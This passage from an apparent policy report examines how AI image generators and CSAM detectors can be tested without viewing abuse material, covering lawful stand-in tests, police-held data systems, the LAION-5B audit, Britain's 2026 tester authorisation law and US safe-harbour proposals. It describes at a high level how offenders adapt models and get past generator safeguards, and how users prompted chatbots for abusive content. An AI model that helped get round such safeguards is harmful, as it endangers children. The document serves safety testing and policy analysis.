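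However, an age classifier does not detect abuse. It would probably flag an adaptor for illustrating school books as readily as one for CSAM. A host would need a separate test for sexual content, and would then have to assume that an adaptor flagged by both tests combines the two. Africa and colleagues accept that their results do not guarantee success on real CSAM adaptors, which combine children and sexual content. They hope that police and safety teams will try the method in more realistic settings.

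### Whether results on stand-ins carry over

*Evaluation without Generation* is unusual because it tested the same methods on both lawful and illegal specialisation. Gaussian probing and raw weights were about equally good at separating adult from ordinary adaptors on Civitai. On the CSAM adaptors, Gaussian probing still worked well, but the AUC for raw weights was only 0.68 to 0.87. A team that looked only at the lawful scores might have chosen raw weights, the weaker method on the CSAM adaptors.

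Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the poor result to having too few CSAM adaptors for a classifier with so many inputs. A substitute test can easily hide this problem because lawful examples are much more plentiful than illegal ones. But the closer lawful tests had already given reasons to distrust the raw weights. In this case, researchers could have made the right choice by asking why a method worked on the substitute, but not by comparing overall scores alone.

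Evidence from image classifiers also suggests that results only partly carry over. In *Detecting sexually explicit content*, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024) built classifiers of explicit images as part of a project to detect CSAM. They believe that some concepts transfer from models trained on adult pornography, but that this approach is incomplete. The difference between an explicit image and an acceptable one can be subtle and depend on context.

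Some conclusions depend on the stand-in more than others. Cretu and colleagues found that filtered models could still produce images of children, and this finding depends little on the use of glasses as the stand-in. Their figure of 12 attempts, however, applies only to a child wearing glasses. It could be too low for CSAM, because sexual content affects the whole body rather than a small part of the face and so might be harder to combine with a child. It could also be too high, because the combination might be easier if the training data contained real CSAM.

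Cretu and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that CSAM is more complex than a child wearing glasses and that they cannot check their choice of stand-in because that would mean generating CSAM. All their target images had faces, and any visible bodies were clothed. The results therefore don't cover poses or images without faces. A more complex stand-in might resemble CSAM more closely, but even an unfiltered model might then need much more training data to produce it.

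Substitute tests are better at exposing a weak defence than at certifying a strong one. If testers can get past a defence in a dozen attempts at a harmless target, the developer has good reason to doubt that it would stop a determined offender. If they fail, they may have tried too few prompts or chosen a target that is harder to produce than CSAM. Cretu and colleagues similarly argue that a low number of attempts needed to get past a defence is enough to reject it, but a high number may not be enough to approve it, since offenders can share computing costs and wait days for a result.

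### Failures that would stay hidden

A safeguard aimed at CSAM is especially hard to test with substitutes. A model that reliably refuses to make sexual images of children should still draw a child with glasses, so requesting that drawing does not test the refusal. With adult images, researchers can sometimes test refusals directly. Mai and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put faces into nude images. About 70% complied and the rest refused. Harmless requests could not have shown which services would refuse.

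A developer could partly solve this by treating a harmless combination, such as children wearing glasses, as if it were forbidden. It could build the same kind of safeguards against images of that combination as it has built against CSAM, and then have red teamers attack them. This would test the developer's general method, but it would not reveal a gap in the real CSAM filter, which might have been trained on fewer or different examples.

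Testers may also choose the wrong thing to measure. Africa and colleagues tried a detector that looked for unusual adaptors without any labels for age. It picked out textures and scenes easily but did no better than chance on age. The builders of such a detector therefore have to choose in advance which property it should look for. If offenders start making material that differs in a property nobody chose, the detector will miss more and more of it while still scoring well on the old substitute.

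Cretu and colleagues suggest studying the generated images in offenders' collections to learn what offenders want, and designing substitutes to match. Most researchers are not allowed to view such collections, so they would need help from people who are.

Mai and colleagues list the choice of substitutes among the field's unsolved problems. They give the example of a team that has built a detector for CSAM-specialised models but has tested it only on substitutes. The team wants to know what its good results mean before giving the detector to people who are allowed to test it on actual CSAM-specialised models.

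Testing the same models on both a substitute and CSAM could show whether results on the substitute are a reliable guide. Suppose an authorised laboratory tested 20 models this way. If the models that did worst on the substitute also did worst on CSAM, developers elsewhere could use the substitute to compare their own models. If the two rankings differed greatly, they would need a better substitute. The laboratory would have to repeat the tests as models changed, but most everyday testing could remain lawful. Kale and colleagues cite Gutfeter and colleagues' work as an early example of this mixed approach because it combines substitute data with controlled access to CSAM.

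## The case for leaving the material with hotlines and police

Hotlines and police can run other people's detectors on the CSAM they already hold without giving anyone a copy. Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Seeing without Looking* that the images should forever remain "private and in sole possession of law enforcement agencies". Others would let hotlines hold the images too, but both groups want as few people as possible to have them, so they want researchers to send their software to the custodians.

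Each new holder adds a person who might leak the files and a computer that someone might break into. Rolan, Dalins and Wilson add in *The Data Airlock* (2022) that vetting people once can create a false sense of security, because their motives may change and their equipment may be compromised later. Dalins is an officer of the Australian Federal Police, which built a system on this principle with Monash University and the national science agency, CSIRO.

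### How the Australian system works

The Data Airlock separates the researchers, the computer that runs their code and the encrypted store of images. A job goes through five steps:

1. A researcher uploads the code for a detector through a website.
2. Police data scientists read the code, looking for anything that could carry images out, and sign it digitally if they approve it.
3. A secure server checks the signature, opens a temporary workspace and obtains a single-use credential for the image store.
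4. The server runs the code on the images while the researcher waits, unable to watch or intervene. It then disconnects the images and deletes the workspace.
5. Police staff inspect the results and release them if they contain no restricted material.

CSIRO describes the aim as protecting people from the data and the data from people. The results may include error rates, graphs and logs, and the detector itself if the job was to train one.

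The most useful results for a company that only wants to test a classifier would be its recall and false positive rate at several thresholds. Suppose a hotline runs the classifier on 1,000 abusive images and 10,000 harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches 960 abusive images and wrongly flags 300 harmless ones. At 0.9, it catches 820 and wrongly flags 10. The company could choose between the two settings without seeing the images. But if it submitted 30 versions and kept the best, it would be tuning its classifier to the test images. The hotline would have to limit attempts or keep a second set of images for the final measurement.

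### Results from Poland and Brazil

In an early published example, *Detecting sexually explicit content*, Gutfeter and colleagues ran their models on the isolated server of the Polish hotline Dyżurnet and received only aggregate results. They tested whether each model could tell explicit images from others, leaving the age of the people shown to a separate model. The main test set had 7,688 images that hotline experts had labelled in detail.

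The researchers also tested the models on a lawful set of adult pornography and harmless video frames. The table shows the share of images that each model classified correctly.

| Training images | Hotline test images | Lawful test images |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline images | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| Lawful images only | 71.0% | 79.4% |
| Hotline and lawful images | 90.2% | 81.1% |

About 64% of the hotline's test images were explicit, so labelling every image explicit would have been right about 64% of the time. The model trained only on lawful images did little better on these images. But it beat the model trained on hotline images when both were tested on lawful images, so a team without access to the hotline would have picked the model that did worse on the hotline's images. Gutfeter and colleagues suspect that the lawful dataset used a different definition of sexual content and contained too many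 near-identical frames. A better lawful dataset might narrow the gap.

The experiment also showed how hard it is to correct a model without seeing its mistakes. The model trained on hotline images wrongly flagged everyday photographs that showed people eating, hands in close-up or a bed. Because these photographs were lawful, the researchers could look at the errors and fix them by adding more harmless pictures to the training data. They could not examine errors on the abusive images in this way.

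Later work in Brazil used images held by the Federal Police. In *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers first ask police what matters in the images, then build a model for a related lawful task, and bring it to the police only for the final test. They tried this with a model that recognises types of indoor scene from a few examples, because police had told them that rooms and objects can be important clues. The results on the police images were promising, although none of the model's parameters had been trained on them.

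*Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) combines seven existing models that assess features such as nudity, age, pose and surroundings. Each model turns an image into a list of numbers, and a small final model uses the combined lists to classify the image as CSAM or not. Only this final model is trained on the police images.

The system reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its recall and the share of harmless images it correctly let through) of 91.9%, and it beat a single general-purpose image model. That may be enough to help an investigator decide which files on a seized computer to open first, but not for use on a large platform. If the system had the same error rate on abusive and harmless images, it would wrongly flag about 810,000 of every 10 million harmless images. The police dataset also defines CSAM as nudity or sexual activity involving a child up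 to age 13, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would perform on images of older teenagers.

### Whether detectors should learn from the images

Testing a detector doesn't change its parameters, but training it stores information about the images in those parameters. Researchers have sometimes reconstructed training images from a model, an attack called model inversion. Ernesto and colleagues therefore think nobody should publish a model trained directly on CSAM. They restrict access even to their small final model, though it learned only from lists of numbers.

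Coelho and colleagues report that, because of this risk, the British government forbids even police from training models on its Child Abuse Image Database. The Australian system allows training, but its users were building tools only for the police, who trusted them not to pass the models on. A company that put such a detector in a public product would need better protection, since outsiders could query it repeatedly.

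A ban on training could also make some abuse images harder to detect. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* says that detectors trained on confirmed abuse images can catch images that a combination of nudity and age detectors would miss, such as those in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. The Polish results also support training on real material, although they come from one hotline and older models.

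### Hashes, signals and embeddings

Companies can obtain some information without using a secure server. Hash lists are the most established kind, and a platform can also use them for a rough test of its classifier. If it runs both tools on every upload, the hash matches identify known CSAM. If 1,000 uploads match the list and the classifier flags 930 of them, its recall on known material is 93%. The platform does not need to build an archive for this test. Recall on new images may well be lower, because the classifier may have been trained on files from the list.

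Companies also share signals about suspected offenders. Through Lantern, a programme the Tech Coalition started in 2023, members exchange email addresses, usernames, hashes and terms used in grooming. During the pilot, the file-hosting service Mega passed on links that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts. A signal is only a reason to investigate, so each company has to check it against its own evidence. Otherwise an innocent person could lose accounts on several services because of one company's mistake. Members could also pool the prompts that offenders try, as Kale and colleagues recommend, but they could not use prompts to test whether a classifier recognises an image.

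Embeddings extracted from CSAM on a company's own service contain more information about the images, but their legal status is unclear and may depend on whether anyone can reconstruct the images from them. Coelho and colleagues cite attacks that recovered image details from hashes produced by Apple's NeuralHash. Other embeddings may not be reversible, but a company would need evidence about the one it uses.

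Once a company has deleted the original files, it can no longer recheck a doubtful label. If it later adopts a better embedding model, it will have to collect new examples, because it cannot convert the old embeddings without the images.

### How David Thiel found abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known search for CSAM by an outside researcher covered LAION-5B, a public collection of almost six billion image links and captions that the German non-profit LAION had compiled from the web. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined whether the links led to CSAM.

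Thiel did not view the suspected images. He used PhotoDNA to find matches to known files and classifiers to find other likely cases. He reported the findings to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view such material, checked what it could. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, about one for every 1.8 million links, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and hash matching finds only known images.

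LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing the dataset with lists of links and hashes from the IWF and the Canadian centre. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. LAION noted that many of these links were probably already dead.

The clean-up could not change copies people had already downloaded or models developers had already trained. Kale and colleagues call retraining from scratch without the harmful data the gold standard for such models, but it can be too expensive. The developer who would have to retrain the model may also not be the person who found the problem.

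Thiel's approach works for any large collection of existing files, provided that custodians have the time to confirm the matches.

### Queues, blind spots and generators

Custodians already have more work than they can easily handle, and analysts who label test images for companies have less time to assess new reports. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023, of which 49% were considered actionable and 63,892 were escalated as likely to involve hands-on abuse of a child, according to slides presented at a meeting of the IETF, an internet standards body. The IWF confirmed CSAM in 312,030 reports in 2025, or about 855 a day.

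The first Data Airlock ran one job at a time, and staff checked all code and results by hand. Suppose 20 companies each submitted one job a week and each job took a day. The system could finish only seven jobs a week, so the backlog would grow by 13 every week. A company that updates its filter every few days would get results for versions it had already replaced.

Limited computing power can also weaken a test. When Suriyakumar and colleagues tested Gaussian probing on CSAM adaptors, they used 512 samples of noise per adaptor for two of the base models but only four for the third, because of computing and security constraints. The third model had the highest rate of false alarms on ordinary adaptors. The small sample may have contributed, although the models also differed in other ways. Police often have modest hardware and need software that runs entirely on their own machines, so the Brazilian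 researchers chose an older, lighter model for their comparison.

Relying on a few custodians also means relying on the images they have. In the Polish dataset, 45% of the people marked in the images were girls and only 3% were boys. A detector could do badly on images of boys with little effect on its overall score. If every company used the same hotline, they could all miss the same weakness.

The first Data Airlock protected the police's images but not the researchers' models, and police staff had to read the submitted code. A company that sells a classifier might avoid such a system because it doesn't want to reveal how the classifier works.

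The most serious gap concerns generators, because a hotline cannot prompt a new one for images. Gaussian probing avoids this problem, but the evidence on CSAM adaptors comes from small samples. Mai and colleagues describe a related difficulty for police who find a suspected CSAM generator on a seized hard drive. Investigators generally need to know which image to look for before they can check whether a model learned from it, and they need known prompts or substantial knowledge of the training data to reconstruct training images.

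### How custodians respond

People who work with the custodians consider some of the delay necessary for security. Dalins and the other designers of the Data Airlock argue that restricted data cannot simply be handed to outside contractors, because someone inside the organisation has to prepare it and notice when something is wrong. They suggest reducing other delays by approving common jobs in advance, checking standard code automatically and running several jobs at once. They also want to protect companies' models, so that suppliers can compare products on the same images without revealing technical details.

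To reduce dependence on one collection, Rolan and colleagues propose a network in which the same approved job runs at several organisations while each keeps its own images. This could show whether a detector works well on one country's files but poorly on another's. In 2022 they were building a second version of the Data Airlock that would work this way. But progress has been slower than promised. When the project was announced in 2019, the police said it would let researchers around the world develop and test algorithms, according to Monash University's *Over-exposed*. In 2022, the version in use served a single police organisation.

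The Brazilian team, which includes a Federal Police member, has found ways for researchers to learn more from tests on images they don't see. It made a chart that linked each point to its image, and police partners viewed the images and described the model's behaviour to the researchers. The team also split the police dataset into fixed training and test sets and gave the splits to the police, so that later studies can be compared with its own. Coelho and colleagues favour methods that learn from a few examples, partly to spare police the distress of labelling thousands more.

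More staff and faster servers would make these arrangements available to more companies, but a hotline would still need permission to create abusive images before it could test a generator's output. Britain's new law could give that permission to a body such as the IWF.

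## The case for government-authorised testers

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (clause 92 at one stage of the bill), which became law on 29 April 2026, allows a British minister to authorise chosen organisations to create abusive images to test AI models. An authorised hotline, charity or developer could then prompt a generator for CSAM to see whether its safeguards work, which they cannot learn from an archive of existing images.

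### Why the government wanted the power

The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, wrote in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images of adults. Developers therefore cannot tell when a safeguard fails or check whether a fix works.

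The case for authorised testers is strongest when a developer needs to check a repair. A developer can learn about some failures without a test, because its monitors and reviewers catch users who have generated abusive images. But to find out whether a repair works, someone has to send similar requests again, and any of them might create another illegal image.

Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who presented the clauses to the House of Lords, made the same case in a November 2025 speech. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, he said testers could face prosecution for images they created while testing. He argued that the defence could help a company "identify weaknesses and design out harmful outputs", and promised strict mandatory safeguards.

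The government announced the plan while reports were rising quickly. The IWF removed 426 items of AI-related abuse material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024, according to Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### How an organisation would become a tester

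Section 111 does not itself create a defence. It allows the Secretary of State, in practice probably the Home Secretary, to create one in three steps:

1. The minister drafts regulations that set out the defence, and both Houses of Parliament vote on the draft.
2. The minister authorises particular people or organisations, without a vote, and can attach conditions.
3. An authorised tester who faces a charge for one of the listed offences can rely on the defence if the act was part of permitted testing.

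The minister can also authorise civil servants, so a government laboratory could do the work.

The Act allows testing for two purposes. Testers may investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, as they might with a suspicious model from an offender's computer. They may also check whether a technology can be used to create such material, as they might with an ordinary commercial generator. The defence can extend to acts "in connection with" the testing, which might include storing an image or showing it to a colleague who labels the results.

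Both purposes concern technology that might create abusive material, so it is less clear whether the defence could cover a classifier tested on its own. A tester who ran a generator together with its filters, as OpenAI did with adult content for Sora 2, would also measure the filters. But a company that wanted CSAM only to train a better classifier would struggle to argue that it was testing what a technology can create.

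The regulations may let the minister change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. They may also set fees to recover the cost of approving and monitoring testers. Breaking a condition could become a crime, punishable only by a fine. The UK government explained in its memorandum that it wanted this option in case a tester seriously breached the safety rules, although it was exploring alternatives. Depending on how the government writes the regulations, a tester who went beyond the authorisation might also lose the defence and be prosecuted for the ordinary offences, some of which carry prison sentences.

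The Act leaves the conditions to the government. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped shape the law, plans to design them with the Home Office after consulting industry, child-safety organisations, police and academics. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes three aims: to prevent leaks, set clear limits on the testing and protect the researchers' wellbeing.

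The limits will affect what testers can learn. Suppose a generator produces an illegal image in one of every 100 attempts. A tester who stopped at the first illegal image would need about 100 attempts on average and would create one illegal image. This would prove that the model can fail but give a poor estimate of how often. A tester who made 10,000 attempts could put the failure rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%, but would create around 100 illegal images. The shorter test may be enough for a developer that only needs to know whether its safeguards can fail. To compare two versions of a filter, the developer would need a test closer in size to the longer one.

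### Which offences the defence can cover

A single test can involve several crimes, so section 112 lists the offences for which the minister may create a defence. The table shows how some of them could apply in England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists.

| What the tester does | Offence the defence could cover |
|---|---|
| Holds a model that an offender adapted to make CSAM | Possessing a child sexual abuse image generator |
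| Generates a realistic abusive image | Making an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child |
| Keeps the image as a record of the failure | Possessing an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child |
| Saves a chatbot's advice on grooming a child | Possessing a "paedophile manual" |
| Generates a fake intimate image of an adult | Creating a purported intimate image of an adult |

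The power in the original bill covered only testing for CSAM. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the new clauses extended it to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming. An authorised tester could therefore examine chatbots as well as image generators. This matters because British law can make it a crime to possess written advice on abusing children.

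In August 2026, the list on the government's website included a new offence on pornographic images of strangulation but omitted two others from the same Act, which cover images of sex between relatives and of sexual activity with someone who is, or pretends to be, under 16. The new pornography offences took effect on 6 November, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026). A tester would still have some protection, because having a "legitimate reason" for possessing these images is a defence.

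The August list also omitted the offences of making or supplying tools that produce fake intimate images, which the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) covers in guidance for police. A tester who built or passed on such a tool would need a defence from elsewhere in the law. The minister can fill such gaps with further regulations, which both Houses must vote on.

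### Holding a generator that is otherwise illegal

Under sections 72 to 74 of the Act, it will also be a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted to create sexual abuse images of children or to help create them. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover an AI model or an adaptor file of a few megabytes. The maximum sentence is five years.

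British law already banned abuse images but not the AI models adapted to make them. The UK government's May 2026 factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, explains that offenders train models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the models to other offenders. The IWF found one web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims.

The Home Office says in its factsheet that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The wording of the Act supports this for ordinary products, since a general-purpose image model is not made or adapted for CSAM even if someone can misuse it. But people who study offenders' models need to possess them. Suriyakumar and colleagues, for example, could test Gaussian probing on CSAM adaptors only because organisations with legal authority gave the project access. In a similar example from the Home Office, the minister permits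 an organisation to possess a generator to find out what it does and help prevent future crime.

Some tests would require making a new generator. For example, Cretu and colleagues trained their filtered models further to see whether the filtering still gave any protection. To repeat that step with CSAM, an authorised laboratory would have to adapt a model to generate it. Section 112 lists the whole image-generator offence, so regulations could permit making a generator as well as possessing one. Ministers may be more reluctant to permit making one, because a leaked generator could produce any number of new images.

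Without an authorisation, a tester could still try to use the defence for people who prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have separate defences. A company could argue that safety testing prevents crime, but it would have to prove this at trial. This defence also covers only the generator, so a company that used the generator to make an image would need the older, narrower defence for making images as well. An authorisation would settle most of these legal questions before the test began.

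The Act protects a hosting platform that unknowingly stores a user's generator, as long as it promptly removes the file or disables access after learning what it is. This gives the platform a strong reason to take the file down, but no clear right to run it and study how it got past the platform's checks. An authorisation would allow the platform or a specialist laboratory to do that work.

### Where the scheme stood in December 2026

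Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but this only gave the minister the power to set up the scheme. By early December the government did not appear to have made any regulations under section 111 or authorised any testers. It could authorise a tester without announcing it, but the authorisation would give no defence without regulations, which require a vote in both Houses. Unless the government has made regulations that went unnoticed, a British company that deliberately generates CSAM for a test is in much the same legal position as before the Act.

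The image-generator offence was not in force in August 2026 either. If it begins before the testing regulations are ready, a laboratory that had lawfully held an offender's model for research may then have to rely on the crime-prevention defence. The government could avoid this by starting the offence and the testing scheme together, though offenders' models would then remain legal for longer.

### What AISI and Thorn ask of companies

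A test is useful only if somebody acts on the result, but section 111 does not require a developer to fix a failing model or delay its release. AISI and Thorn address this in a published safety protocol. They ask developers to design models that are harder to prompt or adapt for CSAM, and they ask hosting platforms and other firms that make models available to control access, look for misuse and have procedures for responding to it.

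The protocol also lists problems that companies cannot yet solve, including how to reliably detect CSAM in training data and model output. AISI hopes the protocol will become an industry baseline, but only encourages companies to adopt it. If an authorised charity found that a popular image model produced CSAM after a few attempts, the protocol says that the developer should strengthen the model and platforms should consider restricting it. Neither the protocol nor section 111 would force them to act, although other laws might.

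AISI does not expect testing alone to solve the problem. A good test result for an open-weight model is little evidence of how safe it will be once offenders have altered it after release. When the government announced the scheme, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said it would "ensure AI systems can be made safe at the source" (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*). That claim is too strong for open-weight models, but it is more plausible for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, where the developer can keep repairing the safeguards.

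### Whether testing should be compulsory

The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the new power but wants developers to be required to test their models, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*, which quotes a call for "a mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision".

A voluntary scheme will probably attract the companies that already take the problem seriously. A careless developer can avoid the fees, the delay and the embarrassment of a bad result by not applying. Not knowing how its model fails may also make it legally safer. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues concluded that a developer's liability under German law depends partly on what it knew and accepted, so a report of repeated failures could become evidence against a company that released the model anyway. A compulsory test would remove this reason to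 avoid finding out.

The contrast with British rules for online platforms also supports the NSPCC's argument. Under Ofcom's new codes, large platforms will be expected to look for previously unseen CSAM in what users share publicly, but section 111 creates no similar expectation that developers will check whether their generators can produce CSAM.

But if every developer had to do its own testing under the provision, many more companies would have to create CSAM, which would conflict with the government's plan to authorise only a few testers. A better version of the duty would require developers to submit their models to an authorised tester. The government would then have to decide which models to include and what counts as a pass. If it set no standard, a developer could meet the duty with a few weak prompts. Even a good result cannot prove that a model never fails, because it covers only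 the kinds of request the testers tried.

Starting with voluntary tests therefore makes sense, because the first testers could learn what a fair test requires before the government imposes one. The case for the NSPCC's demand would be much stronger if developers of widely used generators then declined to take part.

### Who oversees the minister

The Scottish Parliament's committee on delegated powers, which checks the powers that bills give to ministers, examined the testing clauses in the *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill*. Scotland has its own criminal law, and its parliament could have created its own testing defence. The committee asked the UK and Scottish governments why the Act requires the UK minister to consult Scottish ministers, but not to get their consent, before making regulations on matters within the Scottish Parliament's powers.

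The UK government replied that separate powers could lead to different criteria and safeguards, leaving testers unsure of the law. It also thought that waiting for consent could make the scheme too slow. The Scottish government agreed that one system would be more consistent, and warned that a separate one might delay the approval of organisations based in Scotland.

The committee was not fully persuaded, because the two governments could keep the rules consistent by coordinating separate regulations. It still accepted the power in principle and was content with the requirement for a vote at Westminster. It left another committee to consider whether the Scottish Parliament should have a formal role. The Scottish government promised to write to the relevant committee whenever the UK minister used the power.

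Westminster's control is limited too. The original bill required regulations to name any tester outside the government, so Parliament would have voted on each one. Under the Act, Parliament votes on the rules and the minister then chooses the testers. In its memorandum, the Home Office defends this by calling authorisation "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" and pointing out that delays could leave nobody able to test a new kind of generator.

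That is a reasonable answer on speed, and few members of Parliament could judge a laboratory's security anyway. It is less convincing on openness, because section 111 does not require the minister to publish the testers' names, the number of images they create or any of their results. Publishing the location of a CSAM archive could be dangerous, but publishing yearly totals and a list of breaches would carry little risk. Parliament could press for these before it approves the regulations.

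### Too few testers for too many models

AISI expects the government to authorise "a small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities. If there were five and each took two weeks to test a model, they could test about 130 models a year between them. That might cover the main commercial generators, but not every update to them, let alone the adaptors that users share on sites such as Civitai.

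The government has good reasons to keep the number of testers low, since each one adds to the risk of leaks. A few testers could still help the rest of the industry by checking which lawful substitute tests give reliable results.

Who the testers are matters as much as how many there are. A developer knows its model best and can fix it quickly, but it has an interest in finding few failures. A charity or hotline is more independent and may know more about how offenders behave. The IWF supported the plan in the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, calling it a potentially "vital step", and would be an obvious candidate for a tester. However, it might need developers to give it special access, such as a version of the model with some safeguards switched off. Small developers and universities could be left out, especially if the fees are high.

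### Testing for companies that work in several countries

Every offence listed in section 112 belongs to the law of England and Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland, so a British authorisation cannot protect a company from prosecution abroad. This is a serious limitation because many leading developers are American. If a tester in London prompted a model on a server in Virginia, the server might create an illegal image in the United States. If the tester then emailed the image to the company's headquarters in California, the staff there could be receiving CSAM under federal law.

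The image-generator offence, by contrast, can apply to what a company incorporated in the UK does abroad. A British developer that moved the work overseas could therefore still commit the offence, and would also risk breaking local law.

A global company could reduce the risk by keeping the whole test in Britain. It would copy the model to a secure computer there, let authorised staff run the prompts, and send home only failure rates and written descriptions of the weaknesses. This resembles the Data Airlock, except that the model is sent to the testers and the images never leave Britain. The company would have to trust the laboratory with a valuable model, and its engineers in California could not look at the images to work out what had gone wrong. They would also need the British team to test each repair. Doing the same work at home would require a change in American law, which several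 current proposals would make.

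## The case for protecting good-faith testers by statute

The US has no equivalent of the British scheme, so developers there cannot ask the government for permission to generate CSAM in a test. Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer and policy fellow at Stanford University, wants Congress to create a safe harbour instead, a legal rule that shields people from liability if they meet stated conditions. Congress would write the conditions, and officials would not necessarily have to approve each tester.

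### Pfefferkorn's argument

Pfefferkorn made her case in *There’s One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026), a New York Times essay that followed the use of the chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Offenders can try anything to get abusive images out of a model.
2. Responsible companies avoid trying the same things because their staff could face prosecution.
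3. These companies therefore miss weaknesses that offenders can find and use.
4. Congress should protect good-faith testers so that companies can find and fix the weaknesses first.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users uploaded abuse images and asked ChatGPT to describe them in detail, while others tried to engage it in sexual role-play about children. Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" and know that offenders accept no such limits.

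The second premise rests on the federal criminal statutes. Pfefferkorn explained in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, that a tester who prompts a model for CSAM is technically requesting its production, and possesses it if the model complies. Section 230, which protects online companies from many claims over what their users post, does not protect against federal criminal charges.

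The third premise has the least direct evidence. Companies learn about weaknesses from monitoring, tests of prompt filters and lawful substitutes, so they may find many without generating CSAM. Nobody can count the weaknesses that these methods miss without running the forbidden tests. But Pfefferkorn's argument requires only that every lawful test miss some of the same weaknesses, which is likely because harmless requests do not test a model's refusal to sexualise children.

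Her conclusion also assumes that companies would use the protection. The blog Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI, the company behind Grok, has much interest in a safer model. A safe harbour would not make an unwilling company test its models, which is a reason to combine it with other rules. The case for protecting companies that do want to test still holds.

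### What companies say about legal risk

The main evidence that the law deters companies from testing comes from a 2025 interview study by Shelby Grossman, Pfefferkorn and others at Stanford. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, they found that legal risk was hindering red teaming for child sexual abuse material at mainstream companies that build AI models.

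That finding rests on a small part of the study. *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) draws on interviews with 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025, including academics, law enforcement officers and victims. Only eight worked for online platforms, and not all of those platforms were AI companies. The research team recruited people mainly through existing contacts or public contact details, and could not get an interview with any firm that sells AI red teaming. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders fear prosecution, but they cannot show how common the fear is or how many tests companies have abandoned because of it.

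Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that employees did not want to go to prison for doing their jobs, and that companies worried about both legal liability and bad publicity. A safe harbour would help with the legal worries but might do little about the publicity, since a company could still fear headlines about its staff generating sexual images of children.

David Rust-Smith, a senior engineer at the child-safety organisation Thorn, told Tech Policy Press that Thorn would do more red teaming and research on particular models but holds back because it is unclear which parts are legally risky. When one of its own models performs badly, Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to view CSAM.

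AI companies are vaguer about how they test. In 2024 several firms, including Meta, Microsoft and Civitai, committed to Thorn's safety principles, which call for red teaming models for AI-generated CSAM. A spokesperson for Anthropic said that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material and keep assessing what its models can do, but the company did not explain how. A company could meet such a commitment using only written requests or lawful substitutes, so outsiders cannot tell how close any company's testing comes to the legal limit.

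### Fear of prosecution and actual prosecutions

There is no well-known case of US prosecutors charging a company or its staff for testing a model's safeguards in good faith. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix she had seen at least half a dozen federal prosecutions over wholly virtual AI images, but gave no example involving a safety tester. She also said the government had rarely enforced platforms' duties to report and remove CSAM, at least in public. Enforcement may have become even less likely since the government moved many child-safety investigators and prosecutors to immigration cases.

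The lack of prosecutions is only weak evidence that testing is legally safe, because if fear stops companies from generating CSAM in tests, prosecutors have nobody to charge. The penalties are also severe enough to deter people who think a charge unlikely. A conviction for producing an obscene image of a minor carries at least five years in prison, and an employee gains almost nothing personally from running the test. An employee who puts the chance of conviction at one in 1,000 could still reasonably refuse, even if the employer would benefit.

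The choice of remedy depends on what is deterring testers. Congress would have to step in if prosecutors were regularly charging them, but if the problem is mostly uncertainty, a clear official promise not to prosecute might be enough to get some testing started.

### Alternatives to a statute

Pfefferkorn describes several such promises in her interview with Tech Policy Press. The Justice Department could state in a "comfort letter" that it will not prosecute red teaming, or the president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker than legislation, but a later government could withdraw it. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive orders on AI within days of taking office. A report commissioned under one of those orders had noted the legal barriers to red teaming for CSAM.

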